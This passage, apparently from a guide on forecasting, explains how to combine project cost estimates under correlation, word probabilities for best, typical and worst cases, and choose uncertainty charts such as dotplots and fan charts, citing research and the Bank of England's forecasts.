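Past projects can't reveal a problem that is new to this one. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the "premortem" as a way to find such problems before work begins. The leader describes the plan, then tells the team to assume the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone independently writes down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to raise. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager revises the plan.

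Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that a premortem makes people who are overinvested in a project less reckless and helps the team notice early signs of trouble sooner. In one of his examples, someone who had said nothing in earlier meetings pointed out that military software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

The evidence for the technique is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a critical review of the research, traces this figure to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. It reports that participants thought of about 30% more reasons, but that the researchers did not check whether the reasons were any good.

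Two later experiments are more useful. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, although confidence also recovered most after a premortem once students had thought of solutions. Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible than they did the brainstorming teams' risks. The premortem teams also identified more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

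Neither experiment tested whether a premortem makes an 80% range contain the actual result 80% of the time. It may not, because Bloom and colleagues also asked randomly chosen owners to think through scenarios before forecasting and found no effect on accuracy or overconfidence. Newby-Clark and colleagues' students had also ignored their own worst cases. An analyst should probably use a premortem to find conditions that the estimate leaves out, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, and rely on past results for the P10 and P90.

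### Adding up five packages

Suppose a programme consists of five packages, each with the same costs as the $10 million package. The finance team adds up each column and reports a best case of $31 million, a most likely cost of $43.7 million and a worst case of $80 million. None of these totals has the same meaning for the programme as the corresponding figure has for a single package.

The worst case is too high because the packages are unlikely to all go badly at once. If their costs are unrelated, the chance that all five exceed their P90s is one in 100,000. The total can pass $80 million in other ways, such as two packages overrunning enormously, but the others will usually cost less and offset some of the overrun.

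The means still add up, whether or not the costs are related, so this programme has a mean of 5 × $10.7 million, or $53.5 million. To find the ends, the analyst also needs the standard deviation of each package and the correlation between packages. A correlation of 0 means that one package's cost reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in step. For n packages with the same standard deviation s and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

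variance of the total = n × s² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation of one lognormal package is its mean × √(e^(σ²) − 1), which is about $4.06 million here. For five uncorrelated packages, the variance of the total is 5 × 4.06², so the standard deviation is $9.1 million. If each pair of packages has a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard deviation rises to $15.7 million.

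The last step is to fit a lognormal curve with that mean and standard deviation to the total:

- spread of the total, σₜ = √ln(1 + variance ÷ mean²)
- median = mean ÷ e^(σₜ²/2)
- P10 and P90 = median ÷ e^(1.2816σₜ) and median × e^(1.2816σₜ)

A sum of lognormal costs isn't exactly lognormal, but a lognormal distribution is a close fit for packages like these. If the packages differ greatly in size or in the shape of their cost distributions, the analyst should simulate the total several thousand times instead.

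| Programme cost ($ million) | Unrelated costs | Correlation 0.5 | Exactly in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (σₜ) | 0.168 | 0.288 | 0.367 |
| P10 | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Median | 53 | 51 | 50 |
| Mean | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| P90 | 65 | 74 | 80 |
| Chance of more than $80 million | 0.7% | 6% | 10% |
| Chance of less than $43.7 million | 13% | 29% | 36% |

The packages' P90s add up to the programme's P90 only in the last column, where every package goes badly together. In the other two columns, the chance of needing more than $80 million is below one in ten, so a board that holds that amount believing the chance is one in ten is setting aside money that other services could use.

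Adding up the most likely costs gives a total that is much too low. Each package has a 36% chance of costing less than $8.7 million, but if the costs are unrelated, the programme has only a 13% chance of costing less than $43.7 million, because one package that costs $20 million cancels out the savings from several that go well. A finance director who adds up every department's most likely cost should therefore expect to overspend, even if every department's estimate is right.

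Packages in the same programme usually share wage rates, steel prices, weather and estimators, so a correlation of 0.5 is more realistic than none. With that correlation, the programme's best, typical and worst cases are $35 million, $51 million and $74 million. The 0.5 is a judgement, and changing it to zero lowers the P90 by $9 million. If there are past projects to compare, the analyst can check whether those that ran at the same time tended to overrun together. Otherwise, she should calculate the total with a low and a high correlation and show how much it changes.

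Adding more packages reduces the relative uncertainty in the total cost less than people often expect. If the packages' costs are unrelated, the standard deviation falls from 38% of the total for one package to 17% for five and under 4% for a hundred. If their costs have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 29% for five packages and only to 27% for a hundred, because pooling doesn't cancel out risks that affect every package, such as a rise in steel prices.

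Departments can still report the same three figures, provided the finance team doesn't add them up directly. A common shortcut for the mean is 30% of the P10 plus 40% of the median plus 30% of the P90, which gives $10.7 million for the work package. For the standard deviation, Ben-David and colleagues divide the difference between the P90 and the P10 by 2.65. This gives $3.7 million here, which is about a tenth too low because the rule suits a more symmetrical curve.

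When a case is defined by conditions, departments' mean costs can be added together as long as every department assumes the same conditions. For example, if every department estimates its mean cost assuming that steel prices double, the sum is the programme's mean cost in that situation. But if one department assumes a flood, another a strike and a third a bankruptcy, the total describes a year in which all three happen. When the finance team requests worst cases, it should therefore specify the same conditions for every department or ask for percentiles.

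These calculations assume that the package ranges are right. If engineers give the overconfident range of $8 million to $12.5 million for all five packages, and the finance team adds up the ends, the total range is $40 million to $62.5 million. This is close to the correct range for unrelated costs, $42 million to $65 million, because adding the ends overstates the spread by about as much as the narrow package ranges understate it. But if the package costs have a correlation of 0.5, the programme has about a one-in-four chance of costing more than this "worst case". The budgets for individual packages would also still be based on ranges that are too narrow.

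### Shocks missing from the data

In the first survey of 2008, 280 finance chiefs each gave a range for the stock market's return over the next year. The financial crisis followed, and none of the ranges contained the actual return, which Boutros and colleagues put at −47.2%. A range taken from the market's history would have missed it too, because its low end, the P10, is about −13%. One miss doesn't make the historical range wrong, but a planner who had treated −13% as the worst possible return would have been badly unprepared.

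Batchelor (2010), in *Worst-Case Scenarios in Forecasting*, argues that conventional business forecasting models aren't built to show the effects of extreme events, so their worst cases tend to be milder than the worst that later happens. This is partly because a short record can easily contain no example of a rare shock. If a shock has a 5% chance of hitting any one project, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in a record of 20 projects, and a model fitted to that record would give it almost no chance of happening. Even a shock with a 10% chance would be missing from about one in eight such records.

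Data from calm years can also make costs look less related than they are. In those years, one package overruns because of bad ground and another because of a design error, so the analyst may find almost no correlation and calculate a P90 of $65 million for the programme. But a war or a banking crisis would raise all five costs together.

To add such a shock to the calculation, suppose the costs are otherwise unrelated, but there is a 5% chance of an event that makes every package cost 50% more.

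| Five packages, otherwise unrelated | Without the shock | With a 5% chance of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| P90 | $65 million | $68 million |
| Chance of more than $80 million | 0.7% | 3% |

The P90 barely changes, because a shock with a 5% chance lies mostly beyond a one-in-ten outcome, but the chance of a cost above $80 million more than quadruples. A P90 from ordinary data can therefore be reasonable for setting a budget reserve even when the model leaves out some rare events, but a "one in a hundred" figure from the same model is much less reliable. Shocks that are more likely also affect the P90, as the supplier with a 20% chance of failing did for the single package.

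If experts can give even a rough probability for a missing shock, the analyst can include it this way. If they can't, she should leave the three programme figures as they are and give the shock its own row in the template, with a cost for all five packages together.

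## Wording the three cases

The five-package programme has a best case of $35 million, a typical case of $51 million and a worst case of $74 million. Many people who approve its budget will see these figures only in a sentence, such as "it is possible that the programme will cost $74 million". The sentence is defensible, but readers tend to think an outcome described this way is much more likely than it is.

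### Why "possible" often means the top of the range

When researchers ask people to translate "possible" into a probability, the average answer is about 50%. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota studied how people use the word when they can see a range of outcomes. Participants saw a bar chart of projected sea level rise by 2100, ranging from 10 to 18 inches. The most common projection, 14 inches, made up 40% of the total, while 10 and 18 inches made up 10% each. Participants then completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches" with the number they thought most appropriate.

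Three of the experiments used American online workers, and a fourth used psychology students in London. For "possible", 37% of the online workers and 43% of the students chose 18 inches or more. For "unlikely", most of the online workers chose a value outside the range, usually above it. For "virtually certain", some people chose the bottom of the range.

Participants next judged the chance of the rise they had just written down. People who had called an 18-inch rise possible gave it about a 50% chance, although they had seen that only 10% of the projections were that high. A board member who reads the sentence without the chart has even less reason to think of 10%. It is normal for an analyst to call a cost of $74 million "possible" because it is the top of her range, and also normal for a reader to take the word to mean an even chance.

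Psychologists call it the extremity effect when people use words this way to describe the ends of a range. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) also found the effect for "can", "could" and "may" in both Norwegian and English.

### Whether numbers help

Juanchich and Sirota gave some participants a numerical probability instead of the word, and gave others both. The table shows how many chose an extreme value (10 inches or less, or 18 inches or more).

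| Probability in the sentence | Participants | Word only | Number only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (10–33%) | Online workers | 90% | 15% | 62% |
| Unlikely (10–33%) | Students | 89% | 67% | 80% |
| Possible (33–66%) | Online workers | 47% | 18% | 3% |
| Possible (33–66%) | Students | 64% | 36% | 32% |
| Virtually certain (99–100%) | Online workers | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Virtually certain (99–100%) | Students | 46% | 67% | 46% |

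Numbers made extreme choices less common for "unlikely" and "possible", though some of the drops among students were small enough to be due to chance. Numbers didn't help with "virtually certain". Part of the improvement may have come from the arithmetic, because only one value, 14 inches, made up between 33% and 66% of the projections, and anyone who took those figures literally had to choose that middle value.

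No format reliably corrected people's beliefs about how likely outcomes were. Online workers who saw "possible" with its numerical range chose values that made up 37% of the projections on average, but thought those values had a 55% chance of occurring. One problem is that the sentence gives a probability for an exact amount. A budget paper should instead give the 10% chance that the programme will cost *more than* $74 million.

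### What "likely" means for a cost

The extremity effect applies to particular words, which people don't often use when they can choose their own wording. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), participants saw charts of how long computer batteries last or how much jeans shrink. When they could choose both the probability word and the value, only about 15% chose an extreme value. Most chose the most common value and described it with a word such as "likely" or "expected".

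They still overestimated the chance of their chosen value occurring, putting it at 64% on average when its share of the chart was about 30%. When the researchers asked what "likely" meant in a similar sentence, 70% of people took it to mean "about" that amount for the battery and 84% did for the jeans. So most people probably didn't mean "at least this much", a reading that would have made a high probability reasonable.

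When the charts were lopsided, 70% of participants chose the most common value for the battery and 63% for the jeans, while 16% and 12% chose the median. This matters for budgets because the spread of possible costs is usually lopsided too. The programme's most likely cost is about $47 million. A writer who follows ordinary usage would call that the "likely" cost, even though the programme has a 61% chance of costing more.

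Calling a range "likely" is also too vague. In *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed participants the cost estimates for a real Norwegian road, converted to pounds, as a curve with a median of £110 million. The middle 70% of the distribution ran from £75 million to £145 million, but participants did not see those two figures. When asked for the "likely" costs, they gave an average range of £87 million to £132 million. Another group gave an almost equally wide range for the "most likely" costs.

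Other participants didn't see the curve and learned only that experts considered £100 million to £120 million likely or most likely. They gave this narrow range a higher probability than the first two groups gave their own wider ranges. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the narrow range's true probability was only about 23%. A board that reads "likely cost: $45–57 million" will probably also assume a high probability, even if the analyst didn't intend one.

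### Official definitions

Organisations have tried to solve this problem by giving each phrase a fixed numerical meaning. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for a chance above 66% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested these definitions on 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Participants read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.

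One group had no key to the definitions. Another saw the key and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups read sentences that gave a numerical range beside each phrase. The table combines the first two groups into one category and the last two into another.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
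| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The key helped only a little. Even among people who could consult it, 52% gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%, and 13% gave "likely" a range entirely below 66%. Printing numbers in the sentence helped, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official ranges, down from 53%.

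Some of the sentences were confusing, which may explain part of the result. One stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, a double negative that a reader could easily misread. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

Another option is to base the definitions on what readers already think the words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues derived definitions from American readers' estimates and tested them on British and Australian readers. With the IPCC's definitions, only 25–27% of readers' estimates fell in the right range, even though the readers had the key. With the new definitions, 41–50% did. But the new ranges for the two most extreme phrases were wider than the IPCC's, so estimates were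 more likely to fall within them. "Very likely" started at 65% or 75% instead of 90%.

Government bodies also disagree on what probability phrases mean. According to Ho and colleagues, "very likely" meant 80–95% to the US National Intelligence Council and 75–85% to the UK's Defence Intelligence. An official who reads papers from several organisations can't rely on memory for what the phrase means in each one. A budget paper has only three cases to describe, so its author can print the percentages.

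### Phrases that leave out one end

"Up to $74 million" and "at least $35 million" each give only one end of the range. Earlier research described by Juanchich and Sirota found that people often have such limits in mind. When people could add their own phrase to a "possible" prediction, 75% chose the highest value and put "up to" in front of it. Readers may not understand a limit that isn't stated, so Juanchich and Sirota recommend saying whether a figure is a minimum, a maximum or an exact amount.

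That is good advice for a true limit, such as a fixed-price contract. But $74 million is a P90, so the programme has a 10% chance of costing more, and "up to $74 million" implies that it can't. The phrase also doesn't show whether $40 million or $70 million is more likely. "At least $35 million" is wrong in the same way, because the programme has a 10% chance of costing less.

Juanchich and colleagues asked 93 people to rank three statements about a product. People found the "up to" statement more interesting than the one about the average, which may tempt writers to use "up to". They ranked the average statement most useful overall, although its lead over "up to" was clear for only one product, jeans.

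Which end of the range people quote can also depend on the audience. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people describing the same flats told a prospective landlord the highest rent a flat could bring in, but told a prospective tenant the lowest rent they might pay. Similarly, a programme's sponsor can quote only the $35 million and an opponent only the $74 million.

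"Can" and "could" also make an upper limit less firm. In the lake forecasts, students were forgiving when the water rose further than the hydrologist said it "can". This wording protects the forecaster from the boundary effect, but it makes the forecast less useful to a board, which can't tell how much money would cover the cost or how often that amount would fall short.

### Whether a range damages trust

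Analysts may understandably worry that a range will make them look unsure of their work. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the social psychologist Lauren Howe describes a common finding that people are more persuasive when they speak with confidence.

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, tested how stating best and worst cases affects trust, using a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Adding both cases increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not.

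Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that the share of people with high trust was 7.9 percentage points higher when the message included both ends of the range than when it gave a single figure. But when the message also warned that storm surges could worsen the damage in unpredictable ways, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the single figure. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 200 people, so both effects could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

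The storm-surge warning was true, so omitting it would be a poor way to gain trust. An analyst warning a board about a supplier's failure can at least include a rough cost.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes larger tests using news-style reports on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some of the 4,249 participants saw a single figure, others saw the figure with a range, and others saw a statement that the figure could be higher or lower. The table shows the combined effects from four experiments as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

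| Added to the single figure | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement that it could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a range to a single figure lowers trust in the number only slightly. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw only the figure would trust it more than a randomly chosen person who also saw the range about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. With the vague statement instead of the range, this would rise to about 65%. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because readers have learned that the number is less exact than it looked.

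In one of the experiments, a range printed with the central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range without the central figure did. The word "estimated" did no harm, but it didn't make people think the number was uncertain. In another test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

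Those figures described the present or the recent past, but a budget describes the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of figure. In a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a Covid-19 hospital figure lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in the source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly affect trust in the number or the source, but a vague statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number.

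This is reassuring because the range was wide and lopsided, as budget ranges often are. But participants who saw it did not rate the forecast as more uncertain than those who didn't, so some may have paid little attention to it. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general. Howe and colleagues found that communicating uncertainty increased trust, but Kerr and colleagues never found this in their own experiments. Perhaps this is because a single figure for the sea level a century from now seems less believable than one for next week's deaths.

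Averages can hide strong reactions in both directions. In their earlier review, van der Bles and colleagues describe studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A board of ten could easily include one or two members who react badly. Overall, though, a clear range reduces trust too little to justify giving a board a single figure instead.

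### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a draft budget paper describes the programme like this:

> The programme will likely cost around $51 million but could cost as much as $74 million, and there is considerable uncertainty.

A better version is:

> If all the main suppliers stay in business, the completed programme has a 50% chance of costing more than $51 million, a 10% chance of costing more than $74 million and a 10% chance of costing less than $35 million.

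The draft calls $51 million "likely", which many readers would take to mean that the cost will probably be close to that amount. There is only about a 5% chance of a cost between $50 million and $52 million. The new version uses $51 million as a dividing line instead.

The draft uses "possible", "could" and "up to" to describe the $74 million. "Possible" and "could" can make that cost seem about as likely as not, while "up to" makes anything higher seem impossible. "A 10% chance of costing more than $74 million" corrects both impressions and avoids the ambiguous label "P90".

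The draft leaves out the best case. With all three figures, the board can see that money may be left over.

"Considerable uncertainty" has gone because it resembles the vague statements that reduced trust, and the three percentages already give the board more information.

The new sentence begins with its main condition, so the reader sees it before any of the figures. Other entries from the definition template, such as possible design changes, can follow in a separate sentence, as can the cost of a supplier's failure. If the five packages share a supplier whose failure would raise every cost by half, the next sentence could be "If the shared supplier fails, the programme has a 50% chance of costing more than $77 million."

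## Choosing a chart

The rewritten sentence gives the board three points on the range of possible costs. A chart can also show the costs in between, which helps a board that is comparing several budgets or following a forecast over many months. But a chart can mislead in ways that a sentence can't. Asking people which chart they like is a poor way to choose one. In the demand experiment, students rated scenarios as useful even though the scenarios made their forecasts worse. In the most informative studies, researchers pay people to make decisions and compare how well they do with each chart.

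### Tables and interval bars

The plainest display is a table:

| Programme cost ($ million) | Chance of a higher cost |
|---|---|
| 35 | 90% |
| 51 | 50% |
| 74 | 10% |

A table suits a paper that other people will summarise, because readers can copy exact figures from it and don't have to interpret a shape. However, it doesn't show that a cost near $50 million is much more likely than one near $70 million.

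An interval bar is a horizontal line from $35 million to $74 million with a mark at $51 million. The longer stretch to the right of the mark makes it easy to see that the worst case is further from the typical case than the best case is. Readers may mistake the ends for two separate forecasts, like the people who read a temperature bracket as the day's high and low. The UK analysts' guide *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends stating the probability that the bar covers and explaining in words how to read it. It also notes that when a range is drawn on top of a solid column, people tend to wrongly assume that values inside the column are likelier than values just above it.

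A percentile band adds a second shade. For the programme, a pale strip would run from $35 million to $74 million, with a darker strip inside it from $42 million to $62 million and a line at $51 million. The final cost has a 50% chance of landing in the darker strip, a 15% chance of landing in each of the pale parts, and a 10% chance of falling beyond each end of the band.

The choice of percentiles matters because people often act on whether a band crosses a line. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, had more than 900 Americans play the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. Participants saw a wind forecast for the next hour and decided whether to switch the power off in case the wind passed 50 mph. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, and lost 2 cents each time they shut the power off and 10 cents each time they left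 it on and the wind passed 50 mph.

If *p* is the chance of dangerous wind, the expected earnings in cents are:

- switching off: 5p − 2
- leaving the power on: 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p

The two are equal when p is 35%, so a participant should switch the power off above that and leave it on below. The charts had a 50% band, and the wind had a 25% chance of exceeding its upper edge. Someone who switched off whenever the band crossed the 50 mph line would therefore have made the best choice at every level of risk in the experiments. With a 95% band, the same rule would mean switching off at a risk as low as 2.5%. In earlier research that Fygenson and colleagues describe, people doing a similar task were more cautious with a 95% band than with a 50% one.

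An analyst should therefore find out how much risk the board will accept before drawing the band. A board that accepts a 10% chance of overspending can set aside $74 million, the amount at the end of the pale strip. If it accepts a 25% chance, the end of the darker strip is a better guide, and an unlabelled pale strip could lead it to set aside $12 million more than it wanted to.

### Twenty dots

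A quantile dotplot replaces the band with a small number of equally likely outcomes. To draw one with 20 dots, the analyst divides the distribution into 20 slices that each have a 5% chance. She places a dot at the middle of each slice, which means at the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th, and stacks dots that are close together. For the programme, the dots fall like this:

| Final cost ($ million) | Dots |
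|---|---|
| 20–30 | ● |
| 30–40 | ●●● |
| 40–50 | ●●●●● |
| 50–60 | ●●●●● |
| 60–70 | ●●● |
| 70–80 | ●● |
| 80–90 | – |
| 90–100 | ● |

Two of the dots are below $35 million and two are above $74 million. A board member considering a budget of $60 million can count six dots above it and conclude that the programme has about a 30% chance of costing more (the calculated chance is 29%). She can do the same for any budget without asking the analyst for another percentile.

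In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) developed displays for people waiting for buses and asked participants to judge the chance of a bus arriving by a given time. Estimates made with smooth probability curves had about 1.15 times the variance of those made with dotplots. The improvement with dotplots is modest, and it concerns how people read the chart rather than how they use it.

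In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid participants according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. People who saw a 50-dot display earned on average 97% of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. People who read a sentence about the uncertainty did less well, and their results depended on which probability the sentence gave.

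A board may approve a large programme only once, so it may not get to learn from repeated choices as a daily bus passenger can. The experiment is still some of the best evidence for any of these charts, because it measured how good people's decisions were.

Twenty dots can't show rare outcomes. The highest dot is at about $90 million, but the programme has a 1% chance of costing more than $100 million. If a cost that high would be disastrous, the analyst should state the chance of it separately. Dotplots work best for one date or one total, since a row of 30 daily dotplots would be hard to read.

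Cumulative curves did nearly as well as dotplots in the bus experiment. A cumulative curve shows the chance that the cost will stay below each possible figure. The programme's curve would pass through 10% at $35 million, 50% at $51 million and 90% at $74 million. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends this kind of chart for a client who mainly cares about one threshold, such as an approved budget. The most likely cost is harder to spot because it is where the curve is steepest.

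### Fan charts and hurricane cones

A fan chart extends the percentile band over time. The analyst calculates the same percentiles for every future date, joins them and shades the areas between them. In the Bank of England's version, the darkest band should contain the outcome 30 times in 100. With the next pair of bands included, that rises to 60, and the whole fan should contain the outcome 90 times in 100.

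*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with dot plots, box plots, speedometer-style dials and plain ranges, testing them on experts and members of the public. Fan charts best conveyed the expected outcome and the uncertainty together. In the second part of the study, with 1,600 people in the UK, a single-number forecast kept inflation expectations slightly closer to the target at first. After forecast errors, expectations drifted away from the target, but much less among people who had seen a fan chart. Fan charts also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is, which the public consistently underestimates.

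This experiment measured beliefs about inflation, so we can't tell from it whether a fan chart would lead a finance committee to set a better budget. The Bank also published the paper, which makes it less independent than outside research. But the result about errors is encouraging for analysts who worry about the boundary effect, because a wide fan seems to protect a forecaster when the forecast is wrong.

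Fan charts suit quantities that planners follow over time, such as monthly spending or hospital admissions. Readers can still confuse the height of a band with its width, as the nurses did. They may also think the 90% applies to the whole path, when it applies to each quarter separately. If quarters were unrelated, inflation would stay inside the fan for all twelve quarters only 28% of the time. Real quarters are closely related, so the true figure is between 28% and 90%.

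*Presenting and communicating uncertainty* notes that analysts often leave the central line out of a fan chart so that readers don't fixate on it. This is probably a mistake for a budget, because the board needs the median and because van der Bles and colleagues found that a range without a central figure lowered trust more than a range with one.

The cone on US hurricane maps is the best-known relative of the fan chart. Forecasters traditionally draw a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, sized to cover about two-thirds of their errors in recent years, and join the circles into a cone. The cone widens because later positions are harder to predict.

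Many people think the cone on a hurricane forecast map gets wider because the storm is growing, when it widens because the storm's path becomes less certain. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that people were more likely to make this mistake with a cone than with a set of possible tracks. Someone just outside the cone may also feel safe, although the storm's centre leaves the cone about a third of the time and damaging winds extend far from the centre. But people who saw the tracks expected more damage to an oil rig if one of the lines happened to pass over it, even though the lines were only a sample of the possible paths.

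A cone is reasonable for a map, where it shows the general direction of travel and roughly which areas to watch, but it is a bad choice for a budget. Readers could easily mistake a band that widens to the right for a rising cost, and a single shade doesn't show which costs within the band are likelier. If the board needs only the final cost, the 20 dots avoid both problems.

### Several forecasts at once

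When an analyst has several forecasts from different models or teams, combining them into one band hides whether they agree. If three teams expect a cost near $40 million and three others expect one near $70 million, a band with a line at $55 million emphasizes a cost that none of them predicts.

In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of charting climate forecasts for the rest of the century. In their first experiment, 440 Americans saw 22 forecast lines, nine of those lines, a 95% band, or a 95% band with a 50% band inside it. The forecasts were spread evenly, bunched in the middle, split into two groups, or arranged as in the real climate models. Participants then picked the picture that best matched how the forecasts were distributed.

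People were best at recognising how the forecasts were distributed when the chart showed all 22 lines. When the forecasts were spread evenly, people who saw 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to recognise this than people who saw the two-shade band. The bands often led people to assume that the forecasts followed a bell curve when they didn't. Showing nine lines had a smaller advantage over the bands, and no clear advantage when the forecasts formed two groups.

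The test somewhat favoured lines because the answer options were also pictures of lines, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't ask anyone to make a decision, so a board shown lines might understand the spread of forecasts better and still choose the same budget.

Participants also chose which of two high temperatures was a realistic upper limit. Whichever chart they saw, they tended to put the limit at the furthest visible mark. So an analyst who draws nine cost forecasts should say whether the real cost could be higher than all of them, as it easily could if the forecasts share an assumption.

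In a second experiment, with 796 people, the researchers made some of the nine lines thicker or more solid to show that more of the other forecasts were close to them. This had little effect on how well people recognised the overall pattern, but making the outermost lines faint led more people to choose the lower of the two upper limits. Only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so people apparently took faintness to mean that an outcome was less plausible.

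Fading the line of an outlying forecast is useful if that forecast deserves less weight. But a forecast can be far from the others because the team that made it noticed something the other teams missed. If one team of engineers has allowed for bad ground and five haven't, fading its line would make the board less likely to ask about the ground.

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends drawing scenario lines with equal prominence unless someone has estimated the scenarios' likelihoods, and using an even number of scenarios so that readers don't settle on the middle one. This advice doesn't apply to lines for the P10, median and P90, because the median is the middle of the distribution.

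A chart of every combination of conditions quickly becomes confusing. Because the Bank of England's April scenarios changed energy prices and their knock-on effects together, readers couldn't tell how much each contributed. In his speech, Taylor showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of knock-on effect. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, and the knock-on effects mattered more in the second and third. That finding is useful, but a board would understand it more quickly from one sentence than from nine overlapping lines.

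### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England introduced its fan chart in 1996 to show its view of the risks to inflation without suggesting more precision than it had, as Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) explained in *The Inflation Report projections*. The chart also showed whether policymakers thought inflation was more likely to end up above or below the central path. If they thought a high outcome was the bigger risk, they made the fan wider above the path than below it.

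In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation rose much further than it expected. He concluded that the fan charts "should be eliminated", according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. He thought they had weak foundations and that few members of the public understood or used them. Each fan also depended on a single set of assumptions, according to the news report *Bank of England must fix forecasts and technology*. Bernanke wanted the Bank to describe the risks in words and publish scenarios showing how it might change interest rates if the economy didn't develop as expected. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

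Scenarios can't show how often forecasts miss by a given amount, which readers need to know to judge how much to rely on the central path. Bernanke was right, though, that a fan chart can't explain why inflation might miss the forecast or what the Bank would do about it. Taylor argues that the uncertainty would remain if the chart were removed, and that the forecast could then look misleadingly precise. He blames the fan chart's poor reputation partly on what goes into it, including the mixture of past errors with policymakers' judgement.

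The Bank's record partly supports both sides. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the fan charts for inflation were fairly well calibrated, but those for economic growth were less so. A purely statistical method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

Since then the Bank has changed how it presents its forecasts more than once. Its February 2026 report had a central projection with separate scenarios. The April report had three scenarios and no central projection. By July the central projection was back, and the November report has one with fan charts around it, plus two scenarios.

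The Bank may have brought back a central path partly because its committee found it hard to agree without one. In June its chief economist, Huw Pill, said that scenarios had encouraged committee members to focus on their own views, somewhat to the detriment of the collective one, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). A company board could have the same problem if each director picks a favourite scenario and argues for its budget.

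The November projections for inflation are:

| Inflation at the end of the year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

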